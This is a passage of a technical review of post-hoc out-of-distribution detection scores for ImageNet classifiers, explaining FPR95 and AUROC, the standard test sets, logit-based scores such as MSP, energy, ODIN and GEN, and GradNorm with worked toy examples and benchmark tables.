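# Post-hoc out-of-distribution detection scores for pretrained image classifiers: GradNorm, ReAct, DICE, MaxCos, ViM and related methods compared

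## What an out-of-distribution score is and how it is measured

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. The standard list in research comes from ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs. A classifier in everyday use also receives pictures of things outside its list, and it still gives them labels from the list. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying such pictures so that a system can ask a person, move to a safe state or decline to answer.

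An image is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to the classes and the kind of data the classifier was trained on. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it shows none of those classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) applies this definition strictly. A photograph of a flying fox is OOD because ImageNet-1K has no class for that animal. If the photograph also shows oranges in the background, it is not OOD, because "orange" is one of the 1,000 classes.

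An OOD score is a single number for each image that should be high for ID images and low for OOD images. Most methods compute it from the last two steps of the classifier.

### Features, logits and softmax

ResNet-50, the network on which researchers have tried most of these methods, first turns an image x into a vector z of 2,048 activations. These are the penultimate features. A single linear layer then turns z into one number per class, the logits. Class k has a weight vector w_k and a bias b_k, and its logit is

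ℓ_k = w_k · z + b_k

or, for all classes at once, Wz + b, where the rows of W are the weight vectors. The softmax converts logits to probabilities:

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability. People usually call that probability the classifier's confidence.

### Why the confidence is high on unknown things

The softmax probabilities add up to one over the known classes, so the classifier cannot answer "none of these". It could still give an unfamiliar image an even spread, 0.1% for each of 1,000 classes, but this seldom happens, partly because softmax exponentiates the logits. A class whose logit is 3 higher than another's gets about 20 times its probability, so modest differences between logits can produce near-certainty. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural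 Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average confidence of 91%.

Training does nothing to prevent this, because it rewards the network only for separating the known classes from one another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives an image of an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, the classifier can label it confidently, although it looks like neither. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with no crab-related class that confidently labels a crab "clapping".

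*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor makes a ReLU network assign one class a probability close to 1. A ReLU network, whose units output max(0, t), divides the input space into finitely many regions, and on each region its logits are a linear function plus a constant, Vx + a. As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, αx eventually stays in one region. The gaps between the logits then grow in proportion to α, and the probability of the leading class tends to 1. The proof requires only the mild condition that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. The paper notes that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so an image cannot be scaled indefinitely. The softmax alone does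 not cause this high confidence. The same paper proves that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored training points, give almost uniform probabilities far from the data.

### Post-hoc scores and the threshold

One remedy is to train the classifier differently. *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021) sorts the classes into groups and gives each group an extra output, "others", for images that belong outside the group. A post-hoc score is instead computed from an already trained classifier, which is left unchanged. According to *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), post-hoc scores avoid retraining, preserve accuracy on ID images, and don't require OOD images in advance.

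Retraining a classifier to detect OOD images can lower its ID accuracy, but often only slightly. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which benchmarks about 40 detection methods under one protocol, most retraining methods lowered ID accuracy by less than one point. MOS lowered it more, to about 73% from the ordinary ResNet-50's 76%. The detection results are a better argument for post-hoc scores, which gave the best results on ImageNet-1K with an ordinary network, although retraining methods did better on the small CIFAR datasets. The claim that post-hoc scores need no OOD images also needs qualifying. Many have a setting to tune, and both Zhang and colleagues and Krumpl and colleagues tune it on held-out images that include OOD ones.

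*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) groups 21 scores by what they use. Five need only the classifier's output, four first alter the activations or the weights, ten compare features with those of the training data, and two combine features with logits. A few scores outside that list use gradients or earlier layers.

Whatever the score S, the decision rule is the same:

accept x as ID if S(x) ≥ γ, otherwise reject it as OOD.

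γ is usually set so that 95% of ID images are classified as ID. This requires only ID images, which is useful because the OOD images aren't known in advance. Some papers, including the one by Wang and colleagues, define their score so that higher values indicate OOD. Changing the sign of such a score makes it consistent with the convention used here.

### FPR95 and AUROC

Plain accuracy is a poor way to judge a detector. If one image in a hundred is OOD, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time and catches nothing. Two other measures have become standard, and ten invented scores are enough to compute both:

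| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID images | 10, 9, 8, 6, 5 |
| Five OOD images | 7, 4, 3, 2, 1 |

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. Accepting four of the five ID images would give only 80%, so the threshold must be low enough to accept all five, which gives γ = 5. One of the five OOD images, with a score of 7, also passes, so FPR95 is 1/5, or 20%.

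AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, with ties counting half. The five ID and five OOD images form 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The ID images at 10, 9 and 8 score higher than all five OOD images, which accounts for 15 pairs. Those at 6 and 5 score higher than every OOD image except the one at 7, which adds 8 more. AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 92%. A score unrelated to whether an image is ID or OOD gets 50%.

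A single ID image can change FPR95 much more than AUROC. Suppose the last ID image had scored 0.5 instead of 5. The threshold would have to drop to 0.5, every OOD image would pass as ID, and FPR95 would jump from 20% to 100%. AUROC would fall only to 19/25, or 76%. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring few percent of ID images, so a few blurred or mislabelled images in the ID set can largely determine it.

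The error rate at 95% can also depend on whether ID or OOD images count as positive. Most authors choose ID, but Zhang and colleagues choose OOD. With OOD as positive in the ten scores above, a threshold that catches at least 95% of the OOD images has to be above 7, so it wrongly rejects the ID images that scored 6 and 5, which are 40% of the ID images. AUROC is the same under either convention, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out.

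Both measures depend only on how the score ranks inputs, so the score need not be believable as a probability. The digit classifier's confidence averaged 91% on Gaussian noise, but Hendrycks and Gimpel still got an AUROC of 90% by using that confidence as the score, because real digits mostly scored even higher.

Neither measure reflects how rare OOD images are. If a detector with an FPR95 of 20% is run on 10,000 images, 100 of them OOD, it rejects 80 of the OOD images and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 ID images. Only about one in seven rejected images is OOD. For a system that processes many images, few of them OOD, that proportion may matter more than either measure.

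### A new class or a new look

Images can differ from the training data in two ways. In a semantic shift, the image belongs to a class the classifier was not trained on, such as an airplane given to a classifier trained on cats and dogs. In a covariate shift, the class is known but its appearance has changed, as in a pencil sketch or blurred photo of a dog. OOD detection here means detecting semantic shifts, so a detector that rejects the sketch of a dog has made a mistake.

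Existing scores make that mistake often. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, an ImageNet-1K class. The classifier still classified the image as an ostrich with 98% confidence, higher than its confidence on 95.3% of a large set of OOD images. Three more elaborate scores, energy, ViM and ReAct (each covered in a later section), had ranked the original photograph above 99% of those OOD images. After the zoom, they ranked it above only 83.7%, 61.6% and 61.4% respectively. This is only one image, but benchmark results show the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues counted corrupted and restyled images of known classes as ID, most methods lost more than ten points of AUROC on the harder OOD sets.

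The distinction between the two kinds of shift is not always clear. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier for dogs and vehicles. It may in effect have learned "animal" and "vehicle", in which case a cat is arguably a known class with a new appearance. Some researchers set the distinction aside and ask a detector to flag any input the classifier gets wrong, whether or not its class is new. This is a different task, usually called failure detection, and Yang and colleagues found that none of the newer scores beat plain softmax confidence on it.

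### The usual test sets

Early experiments used small images and ten or a hundred classes, and their results transfer badly to larger numbers of classes. Huang and Li trained one architecture on growing subsets of ImageNet and used the softmax confidence as the score. FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000. They then assembled OOD images for the full 1,000 classes from four existing databases, and most later papers report results on these four datasets.

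Other test sets are designed to be harder. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) built ImageNet-O from images in the full ImageNet database that fall outside the 1,000 classes of its ImageNet-1K subset, keeping those that a ResNet-50 confidently placed in one of the 1,000 classes. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) selected classes close in meaning to the training classes, using WordNet, a tree of English concepts that includes ImageNet's classes. It added up each candidate class's distance in the tree to all 1,000 training classes and put 1,000 of the nearest candidates into SSB-hard, the hard half of its Semantic Shift Benchmark.

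| Test set | Contents | Compiled by |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (four-dataset suite) | 10,000 photographs from 110 plant classes absent from ImageNet-1K | Huang and Li |
| SUN (four-dataset suite) | 10,000 scenes in 50 nature-related categories, such as forest and iceberg | Huang and Li |
| Places (four-dataset suite) | 10,000 scenes in 50 categories from a second scene database | Huang and Li |
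| Textures (four-dataset suite) | 5,640 images of surface patterns, the whole of an existing dataset | Huang and Li |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 varied Flickr photographs, picked one by one | Wang and colleagues |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 images that a ResNet-50 confidently misread as a known class | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| SSB-hard | 50,000 images from 1,000 classes close in meaning to the training classes (OpenOOD uses 49,000 from 980) | Vaze and colleagues |
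| NINCO | 5,879 images in 64 classes, each inspected for stray ID objects | Bitterwolf and colleagues |

NINCO stands for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It was built because several of the older sets contain many images of ID classes. The section on what the test sets measure discusses the size and effects of this problem. NINCO also comes with unit tests, which are simple synthetic images that any detector should reject, meant to imitate events such as a camera failure.

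Near-OOD images closely resemble the training classes, while far-OOD images clearly differ from them. The common division for ImageNet-1K comes from OpenOOD, which treats SSB-hard and NINCO as near and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far. Zhang and colleagues found no clean way to divide the datasets by meaning when the training set has 1,000 varied classes, so they divided them by observed difficulty. Near-OOD sets are therefore harder partly because of how they were chosen. But Vaze and colleagues sorted their classes by meaning alone, and a ResNet-50's AUROC was still five to six points lower on the hard half than on the easy half.

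In practice, far-OOD images are much easier to detect than near-OOD images. On OpenOOD, softmax confidence gets an AUROC of 85.23% on the far group and 76.02% on the near group. The best post-hoc score in the same comparison gets 95.74% and 78.17%, so most of the improvement over the baseline is on far-OOD images. In an extreme case, Rozumnyi and colleagues collected 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that are mislabeled and show no ImageNet-1K class. They tested 21 post-hoc scores on eight strong classifiers, and the best combination of score and classifier still had an FPR95 of 64.4%.

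### Two example inputs, A and B

One small classifier and two inputs will serve for every score in the sections that follow. The whole example is an invention, with numbers easy enough to check by hand. There are four features and three classes, and the bias b is 0:

- w1 = (1, 0, 0, 0.5)
- w2 = (0, 1, 0, 0)
- w3 = (0, 0, 1, 0)

The training features are (4, 1, 1, 0), (1, 4, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 4, 0), one for each class, so they are also the class means. The fourth feature is zero in all three, so the weight of 0.5 that connects it to class 1 does not affect the output for any training image, and no training error could have corrected it.

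Input A is ID and has z = (4, 1, 1, 0), exactly the mean of class 1. Input B is OOD and has z = (1, 1, 1, 6): weak on everything the classes use, and strong on a feature that was silent throughout training. Their logits are

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 | 1 | 1 |

Both inputs get the logits (4, 1, 1), so the softmax gives both a 91% probability of class 1. The inputs differ clearly in z, but the last layer discards that difference, so no score that depends only on the logits can separate them.

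Moving from A to B changes z by (−3, 0, 0, 6), and W maps that change to zero. In a real network such as ResNet-50, which maps 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, z can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that deliberately used such directions to alter images until they resembled nothing in the training data, while the classifier stayed confident.

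A and B show what can happen but not how often it does, and the evidence on frequency varies with the images. On Textures, Wang and colleagues reached an AUROC of 95.50% with a score that uses only how much of z lies outside the directions that affect the logits. Scores of this kind, which ignore class, did worse on iNaturalist, where the differences between plants are subtle.

Sometimes a network's features do not distinguish OOD images from ID ones. Li and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and a standard distance-based score got an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. They also trained a linear classifier on ImageNet features from both ID and OOD images, an advantage no real detector has. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the two on the harder OOD sets.

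## Scores from the logits: softmax probability, maximum logit and energy

A classifier's logits are enough to compute the oldest and simplest post-hoc scores. Three of them have one-line formulas, in which ℓ_max is the largest logit:

MSP = exp(ℓ_max) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

maximum logit = ℓ_max

energy = log Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

MSP, the maximum softmax probability, is the classifier's confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline score.

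*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit for classifiers with many classes. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score, named after energy-based models, which assign low values to familiar inputs. The formula above reverses the sign so that higher scores indicate ID inputs.

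The example inputs A and B both have the logits (4, 1, 1), so they tie on all three scores. The exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 2.72, which add up to 60.03. MSP is therefore 54.60/60.03 = 0.909, the maximum logit is 4, and energy is log 60.03 = 4.095.

### What the softmax discards

Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c). The factor cancels in the softmax:

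exp(ℓ_k + c) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j + c) = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

MSP stays the same, while the maximum logit and energy both rise by c. MSP thus depends only on the differences between logits, and the other two scores also depend on their overall level. Taking the logarithm of MSP shows how the three are related:

log MSP = maximum logit − energy

Liu, Owens and colleagues argue that this subtraction makes MSP a poor score. The maximum logit and energy both tend to be higher for ID images, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what distinguishes ID from OOD. In their example, a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, had a confidence of 1.0 on an ID image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, but the energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

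Energy usually stays close to the maximum logit. By the same equation, the two differ by −log MSP, which is only 0.01 at a confidence of 99% and 0.69 at 50%. The difference is largest when all K logits are equal, at log K, or 6.9 for 1,000 classes.

Liu, Owens and colleagues also give energy a theoretical basis. If ℓ_k is read as the log of an unnormalized joint density of the image and class k, then energy is the log density of the image, up to a constant, and an image with low energy in this sign convention would be rare. But ordinary training does not determine that density. The training loss for an image of class y is energy − ℓ_y, which stays the same if a constant is added to all of the image's logits, and the constant can differ from image to image. Liu, Owens and colleagues argue that training raises the logit of the correct class, which dominates the sum in the energy for most training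 images, and so tends to raise the energy of those images. Only experiments can show how well this tendency separates ID from OOD images.

Energy mostly outperformed MSP in the experiments in "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection". With a CIFAR-10 classifier and six OOD sets, the average FPR95 fell from 51.04% with MSP to 33.01% with energy. Average AUROC rose by only about one point, from 90.90% to 91.88%, and AUROC on Textures fell from 88.50% to 85.22%.

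### Doubt between known classes

A low MSP does not always mean that an image is unfamiliar. ImageNet-1K has many classes that look alike, including many breeds of dog. If a photograph shows a dog that could belong to either of two breeds, the classifier may split the probability between them, so its confidence falls to about 50% even though the image is ID. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues give this as the reason MSP works less well with many classes.

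A few sets of logits for the three-class example show how each score responds:

| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 1): inputs A and B | 0.909 | 4 | 4.095 |
| (3, 0, 0): the same logits, each lowered by 1 | 0.909 | 3 | 3.095 |
| (4, 4, 1): strong evidence for two classes | 0.488 | 4 | 4.718 |
| (3.5, 3.5, 3.5): equal evidence for every class | 0.333 | 3.5 | 4.599 |

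The dog of uncertain breed could produce the logits (4, 4, 1). MSP ranks it far below A, but the maximum logit ranks them equally because a second high logit doesn't lower the maximum.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. Replacing MSP with the maximum logit raised AUROC from 80% to 87% on Textures, and from 79% to 83% and 75% to 77% on two sets of scene images. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes overlap little, average AUROC rose only from 90.08% to 90.22%. The maximum logit also did better on street scenes, where a classifier labels every pixel. MSP marks many pixels along the border between, say, a road and a building as anomalies, because confidence drops there. The maximum logit made this mistake less often. They suggest that one class's logit rises as the other's falls, so the larger of the two changes little.

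Energy has its own weakness, which is that if two images have the same maximum logit, the one with the lower MSP gets the higher energy, because energy equals the maximum logit minus log MSP. The logits (3.5, 3.5, 3.5) favour no class, yet their energy is higher than A's. This can matter in practice because OOD images may resemble many classes a little. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared ImageNet photographs with iNaturalist plants using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The OOD plant images had lower maximum logits but higher logits for the remaining classes.

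A low maximum logit or energy doesn't always mean that the input is novel either. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the photograph of an ostrich, a known class, and the change in appearance lowered the logits overall, although the classifier still recognized the bird. The later section on MaxCos splits the maximum logit into an angle and a feature norm, which helps locate such changes.

### ODIN

ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, keeps the softmax but changes what goes into it. It first divides the logits by a temperature T, often 1,000:

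S(x; T) = max_k exp(ℓ_k / T) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j / T)

It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises this score, and computes the score again on the altered image x̃:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log S(x; T))

ODIN(x) = S(x̃; T)

The temperature changes which classes matter. At T = 1, a class whose logit is 10 below the largest adds only exp(−10), or 0.00005, to the denominator when the largest class adds 1. MSP therefore depends mostly on the closest few rivals. When T is very large, exp(−d/T) is approximately 1 − d/T for a gap d, and so

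S(x; T) ≈ 1 / (K − (1/T) Σ_j (ℓ_max − ℓ_j))

At a high temperature, the ranking depends on the average gap between the largest logit and the rest, which a second high logit hardly changes. If one of 1,000 classes has a logit of 10 and the others have 0, MSP is 0.957 and the average gap is 10. If a second class also reaches 10, MSP falls to 0.489, but the average gap falls only to 9.99. A high temperature therefore reduces the effect of ambiguity between two similar classes, but the score still doesn't reflect the overall level of the logits, because adding a constant to all of them leaves every gap unchanged. LogitGap, which Liang, Hou and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the average gap directly but leaves out the smallest logits, which they found to be mostly noise.

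The change to the pixels, a small step of size ε, raises log S by about ε times the L1 norm of its gradient (the sum of the gradient's absolute values over all pixels). Liang, Li and Srikant found that this gradient tends to be larger for ID images, even when an ID and an OOD image start with the same score. The step therefore tends to raise ID scores more. It requires a backward pass and a second forward pass through the network.

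With T = 1,000 and no pixel change, A and B tie again, both scoring 0.3340. The pixel change could separate them, since the gradient also depends on how the earlier layers turn pixels into features, but the example has no earlier layers with which to test this.

ODIN's first results were impressive but came from easy tests. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and shrunken ImageNet photographs as OOD images, ODIN lowered FPR95 from 40.8% to 7.5%. Zhang and colleagues later excluded these images from their benchmark because resizing had left obvious artifacts that made detection trivial. Liang, Li and Srikant had also tuned T and ε separately for each OOD set on 1,000 of its images, although they reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant. In a harder test, they trained on 80 of the classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as OOD, and ODIN lowered the DenseNet's FPR95 only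 from 84.1% to 81.1%.

### KL matching and GEN

KL matching deals with similar classes by learning what a normal prediction looks like for each one. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues take ID images that the classifier assigns to class k and average their softmax outputs, which gives a template d_k. The score compares a new image's probabilities p with every template:

KL matching = −min_k Σ_j p_j log(p_j / d_k,j)

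The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If images of one breed regularly receive 50% for that breed and 40% for another, a new image with the same split is normal and gets a high score. In the small example, the template for class 1 equals the softmax output of A and B, so both get 0, the highest possible score.

The method needs ID images to build the templates, but it doesn't need labels. With K classes there are K templates of K numbers each, so storage and computation grow with the square of K. According to *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), this is manageable for 1,000 classes but quickly becomes impractical for tens of thousands. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues preferred the maximum logit because it performed about as well without the additional data.

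GEN, short for generalized entropy, needs only the probabilities. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, designed it for deployed classifiers whose features and training data are unavailable. With the probabilities sorted from largest to smallest,

GEN = −Σ_{m=1}^{M} p_m^γ (1 − p_m)^γ

GEN sets γ to 0.1 and, for ImageNet-1K, M to 100. The sum is zero when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The small exponent makes the sum very sensitive to classes with low probability. A probability of 0.001 adds about 0.50, and one a thousand times smaller still adds about 0.25. Hundreds of tiny, essentially random probabilities could therefore dominate the score, so GEN keeps only the largest 100. In the small example, A and B both score −2.24 when all three classes are included.

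GEN can distinguish images that get the same MSP score, because two images with the same top probability may differ in how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. But GEN also uses only the softmax output, so like MSP it discards the overall level of the logits.

### Results on ImageNet

Early ImageNet comparisons favored energy and ODIN over MSP. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, published these baselines for a ResNet-50 on the four-dataset suite. The first five columns of numbers are FPR95:

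| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 54.99 | 70.83 | 73.99 | 68.00 | 66.95 | 81.99 |
| ODIN | 47.66 | 60.15 | 67.89 | 50.23 | 56.48 | 85.41 |
| Energy | 55.72 | 59.26 | 64.92 | 53.72 | 58.41 | 86.17 |

ODIN had the lowest average FPR95 and energy had the highest average AUROC, but both accepted more than half of the OOD images. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, as the starting point for methods such as ReAct, which clips large activations before computing energy.

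Energy's advantage over MSP also depends on the classifier. Liu, Lochman and Zach tested six ImageNet classifiers on OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. The table gives average AUROC for three of the classifiers and for all six. ResNet-50-D is a refined ResNet-50. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

| Score | ResNet-50-D | ViT | Swin | All six |
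|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.99 | 89.33 | 87.58 | 81.55 |
| Maximum logit | 75.47 | 94.56 | 88.42 | 81.85 |
| Energy | 71.25 | 94.89 | 87.81 | 80.08 |
| ODIN | 75.27 | 94.57 | 88.00 | 81.98 |
| KL matching | 82.66 | 90.81 | 88.80 | 85.07 |
| GEN | 82.75 | 94.31 | 91.46 | 85.74 |

Energy was the best of these scores on ViT and the worst on ResNet-50-D, where it was almost seven points below MSP. Including the small logits appears to be part of the reason. The supplement to *GEN* reports energy computed from only the largest M logits, and AUROC fell as M grew for most of the classifiers, but not for ViT.

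GEN had the best average across the six classifiers, about four points above MSP, though its average FPR95 was still 54.53%. Some of that lead may come from tuning, because Liu, Lochman and Zach acknowledge that the usual protocol chooses settings on the same datasets it uses for evaluation. They therefore also tested the scores on SUN and Places, which they had not used before. GEN's lead over MSP there was less than one point, with an average AUROC of 83.89% against 83.08%, while energy averaged 78.11%.

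In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the other logit scores beat MSP mainly on far-OOD images. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the maximum logit reached an AUROC of 89.57% on far-OOD images, and energy and ODIN both reached 89.47%, about four points above MSP. On near-OOD images, the maximum logit reached 76.46%, energy 75.89% and ODIN 74.75%, all within about a point of MSP. The best logit score on near-OOD images was MSP with a moderate temperature, at 77.14%. ASH, which prunes activations before computing energy, was the best post-hoc score in the benchmark. It beat the best logit score by one point on near-OOD images and by six on far-OOD images.

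More recent work suggests that logit scores do better relative to other scores on classifiers with modern training. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50s, trained on ImageNet by different methods, using eight OOD test sets. Among classifiers less accurate than the original ResNet-50, MSP and GEN improved steeply as accuracy rose. Above that accuracy, ReAct and SCALE, which also alters activations, declined markedly, while GEN hardly declined and KL matching did not. Scores that depend on the size of the logits may decline more, because they also found that strong regularization during training narrows the range of maximum logits and makes those of ID and OOD images overlap more.

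## GradNorm: the size of the last-layer gradient

GradNorm uses the penultimate features as well as the softmax output, so it can separate A from B, which tie on every score computed from the logits. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, presented it as a way to use gradients. A gradient gives, for each weight in a network, the rate at which a loss changes as that weight changes. Training computes gradients by backpropagation, a pass backward through the network, and uses them to adjust the weights. GradNorm takes the gradient for a single test image, leaves the weights alone and uses only the gradient's size. (ODIN also needs a gradient, but only to alter the pixels.)

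A loss normally needs a correct label, and a test image has none. GradNorm therefore compares the softmax output p with the uniform distribution u, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

D = Σ_k (1/K) log((1/K) / p_k)

The score is the L1 norm of the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights, where W_ki connects feature i to class k:

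GradNorm = Σ_k Σ_i |∂D/∂W_ki|

Huang and colleagues expected the gradient to be larger for ID images. The classifier usually puts most of its probability on one class for these images, which makes its output far from uniform and should therefore produce a large gradient.

In 2020, Jinsol Lee and Ghassan AlRegib used gradients of a similar loss but expected the opposite, that an unfamiliar image would require larger changes to the network. Their method did not depend on which expectation was right, because they trained a second classifier on the gradient sizes of ID and OOD images. Huang and colleagues tested this method on ImageNet, using random noise in place of the OOD training images. Its average FPR95 on the four-dataset suite was 70.15%, compared with 54.70% for GradNorm.

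### The gradient as a product

The GradNorm formula appears to require a backward pass, but a short derivation removes it. The log of a softmax probability is log p_k = ℓ_k − log Σ_j exp(ℓ_j). Substituting this into the loss gives

D = log Σ_j exp(ℓ_j) − (1/K) Σ_k ℓ_k − log K

The first term is the energy score, and its derivative with respect to ℓ_k is p_k. The second term contributes −1/K and the third is constant, so

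∂D/∂ℓ_k = p_k − 1/K

The logit is ℓ_k = Σ_i W_ki z_i + b_k, which changes at the rate z_i as W_ki changes. By the chain rule,

∂D/∂W_ki = (p_k − 1/K) z_i

Every entry of the gradient is thus a number that depends only on the class times a number that depends only on the feature. The sum of the absolute values splits in the same way:

GradNorm = (Σ_i |z_i|) × (Σ_k |p_k − 1/K|) = U × V / K

U = Σ_i |z_i|

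V = Σ_k |1 − K p_k|

U is the L1 norm of the features. V is zero when the softmax output is uniform and grows as the probability concentrates. An ordinary forward pass produces both z and p, so GradNorm requires almost no computation beyond classifying the image. A temperature T other than 1 changes p and divides the result by T.

Unlike MSP, V mainly penalizes probability that is spread thinly over many classes. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) point out in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that V is a multiple of the total variation distance between p and the uniform distribution, which is half the sum of |p_k − 1/K|. With 1,000 classes, this distance is 0.999 if one class has all the probability and 0.998 if two classes have 50% each. An image of a dog that could be either of two breeds can therefore have nearly the maximum V, although its MSP is only 0.5. If one class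 has 90% and the other 999 share the rest equally, the distance falls to 0.899.

### A and B

Both example inputs have the softmax output (0.909, 0.045, 0.045), so they have the same V:

V = |1 − 3 × 0.909| + 2 × |1 − 3 × 0.045| = 3.457

Only U differs:

| | Features | U | V | GradNorm = U × V / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ID) | (4, 1, 1, 0) | 6 | 3.457 | 6.91 |
| B (OOD) | (1, 1, 1, 6) | 9 | 3.457 | 10.37 |

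GradNorm ranks the two inputs in the wrong order. U counts all activation equally, including activation in a feature that was inactive throughout training, so the fourth feature raises B's score.

On real images, GradNorm depends on ID images having larger features in total than OOD images. Huang and colleagues plotted U and V and found that both tended to be higher for ID images than for OOD images, though with considerable overlap. The later section on MaxCos discusses using the feature norm alone as a score.

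### The results of 2021

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a ResNetv2-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50 that Google had trained on ImageNet-1K. The first five columns of numbers are FPR95 on the four-dataset suite:

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 63.69 | 79.98 | 81.44 | 82.73 | 76.96 | 79.29 |
| ODIN | 62.69 | 71.67 | 76.27 | 81.31 | 72.99 | 82.56 |
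| Energy | 64.91 | 65.33 | 73.02 | 80.87 | 71.03 | 82.74 |
| GradNorm | 50.03 | 46.48 | 60.86 | 61.42 | 54.70 | 86.31 |

GradNorm's average FPR95 was 16 points lower than energy's, a large improvement at the time, and GradNorm did better on all four datasets. It raised AUROC by less than four points. On a DenseNet-121, GradNorm lowered FPR95 from 51.29% with energy to 41.00%, but raised AUROC by less than one point.

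*GradOrth* (Behpour, Doan and colleagues, 2023) reports an average FPR95 of 40.29% for GradNorm on the usual ResNet-50. That is better than energy's 58.41% but worse than the 31.43% of ReAct, which dates from the same year as GradNorm. GradNorm also does worse on classifiers trained with newer recipes, as a later section explains.

GradNorm's results depend heavily on the network, even on one small dataset. Several papers have tested it with CIFAR-10 as the training data and photographs of house numbers as the OOD images. Huang and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 17.76% on a ResNet-20, and Behpour and colleagues measured 18.63% on a DenseNet-101. *GAIA* (2023), which proposes a different gradient score, reports 62.47% on a ResNet-34 and 49.60% on a Wide ResNet. On both networks in *GAIA*, GradNorm's FPR95 averaged over five OOD sets was worse than MSP's, by 14 and 29 points. The networks'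 training may explain part of the difference, but GradNorm can't be relied on to beat MSP.

### What the ablations found

Huang and colleagues also changed one part of GradNorm at a time, always on the ResNetv2-101 and the four-dataset suite:

| Variant | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 54.70 | 86.31 |
| U alone | 71.00 | 74.65 |
| V alone | 73.18 | 81.66 |
| Gradient of all parameters | 69.35 | 81.14 |
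| Gradient of the fourth block only | 65.07 | 85.11 |
| L2 norm instead of L1 | 76.83 | 79.00 |
| L0.8 norm instead of L1 | 55.80 | 84.84 |
| Temperature 0.0625 | 70.95 | 74.74 |
| Temperature 1,024 | 70.87 | 76.75 |

The product of U and V works much better than either factor alone. Neither factor has a higher AUROC than the energy score, but they misclassify different images, so an OOD image gets a high score only if it has both large features and a concentrated prediction.

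The temperature results are consistent with the derivation. At a temperature of 0.0625, the softmax multiplies every gap between logits by 16 and puts nearly all the probability on one class for most images. V then hardly varies, so the score should reduce to U, and the score's FPR95 and AUROC are almost identical to those of U alone. A temperature of 1 gave the best average, although 2 was better on SUN and Places.

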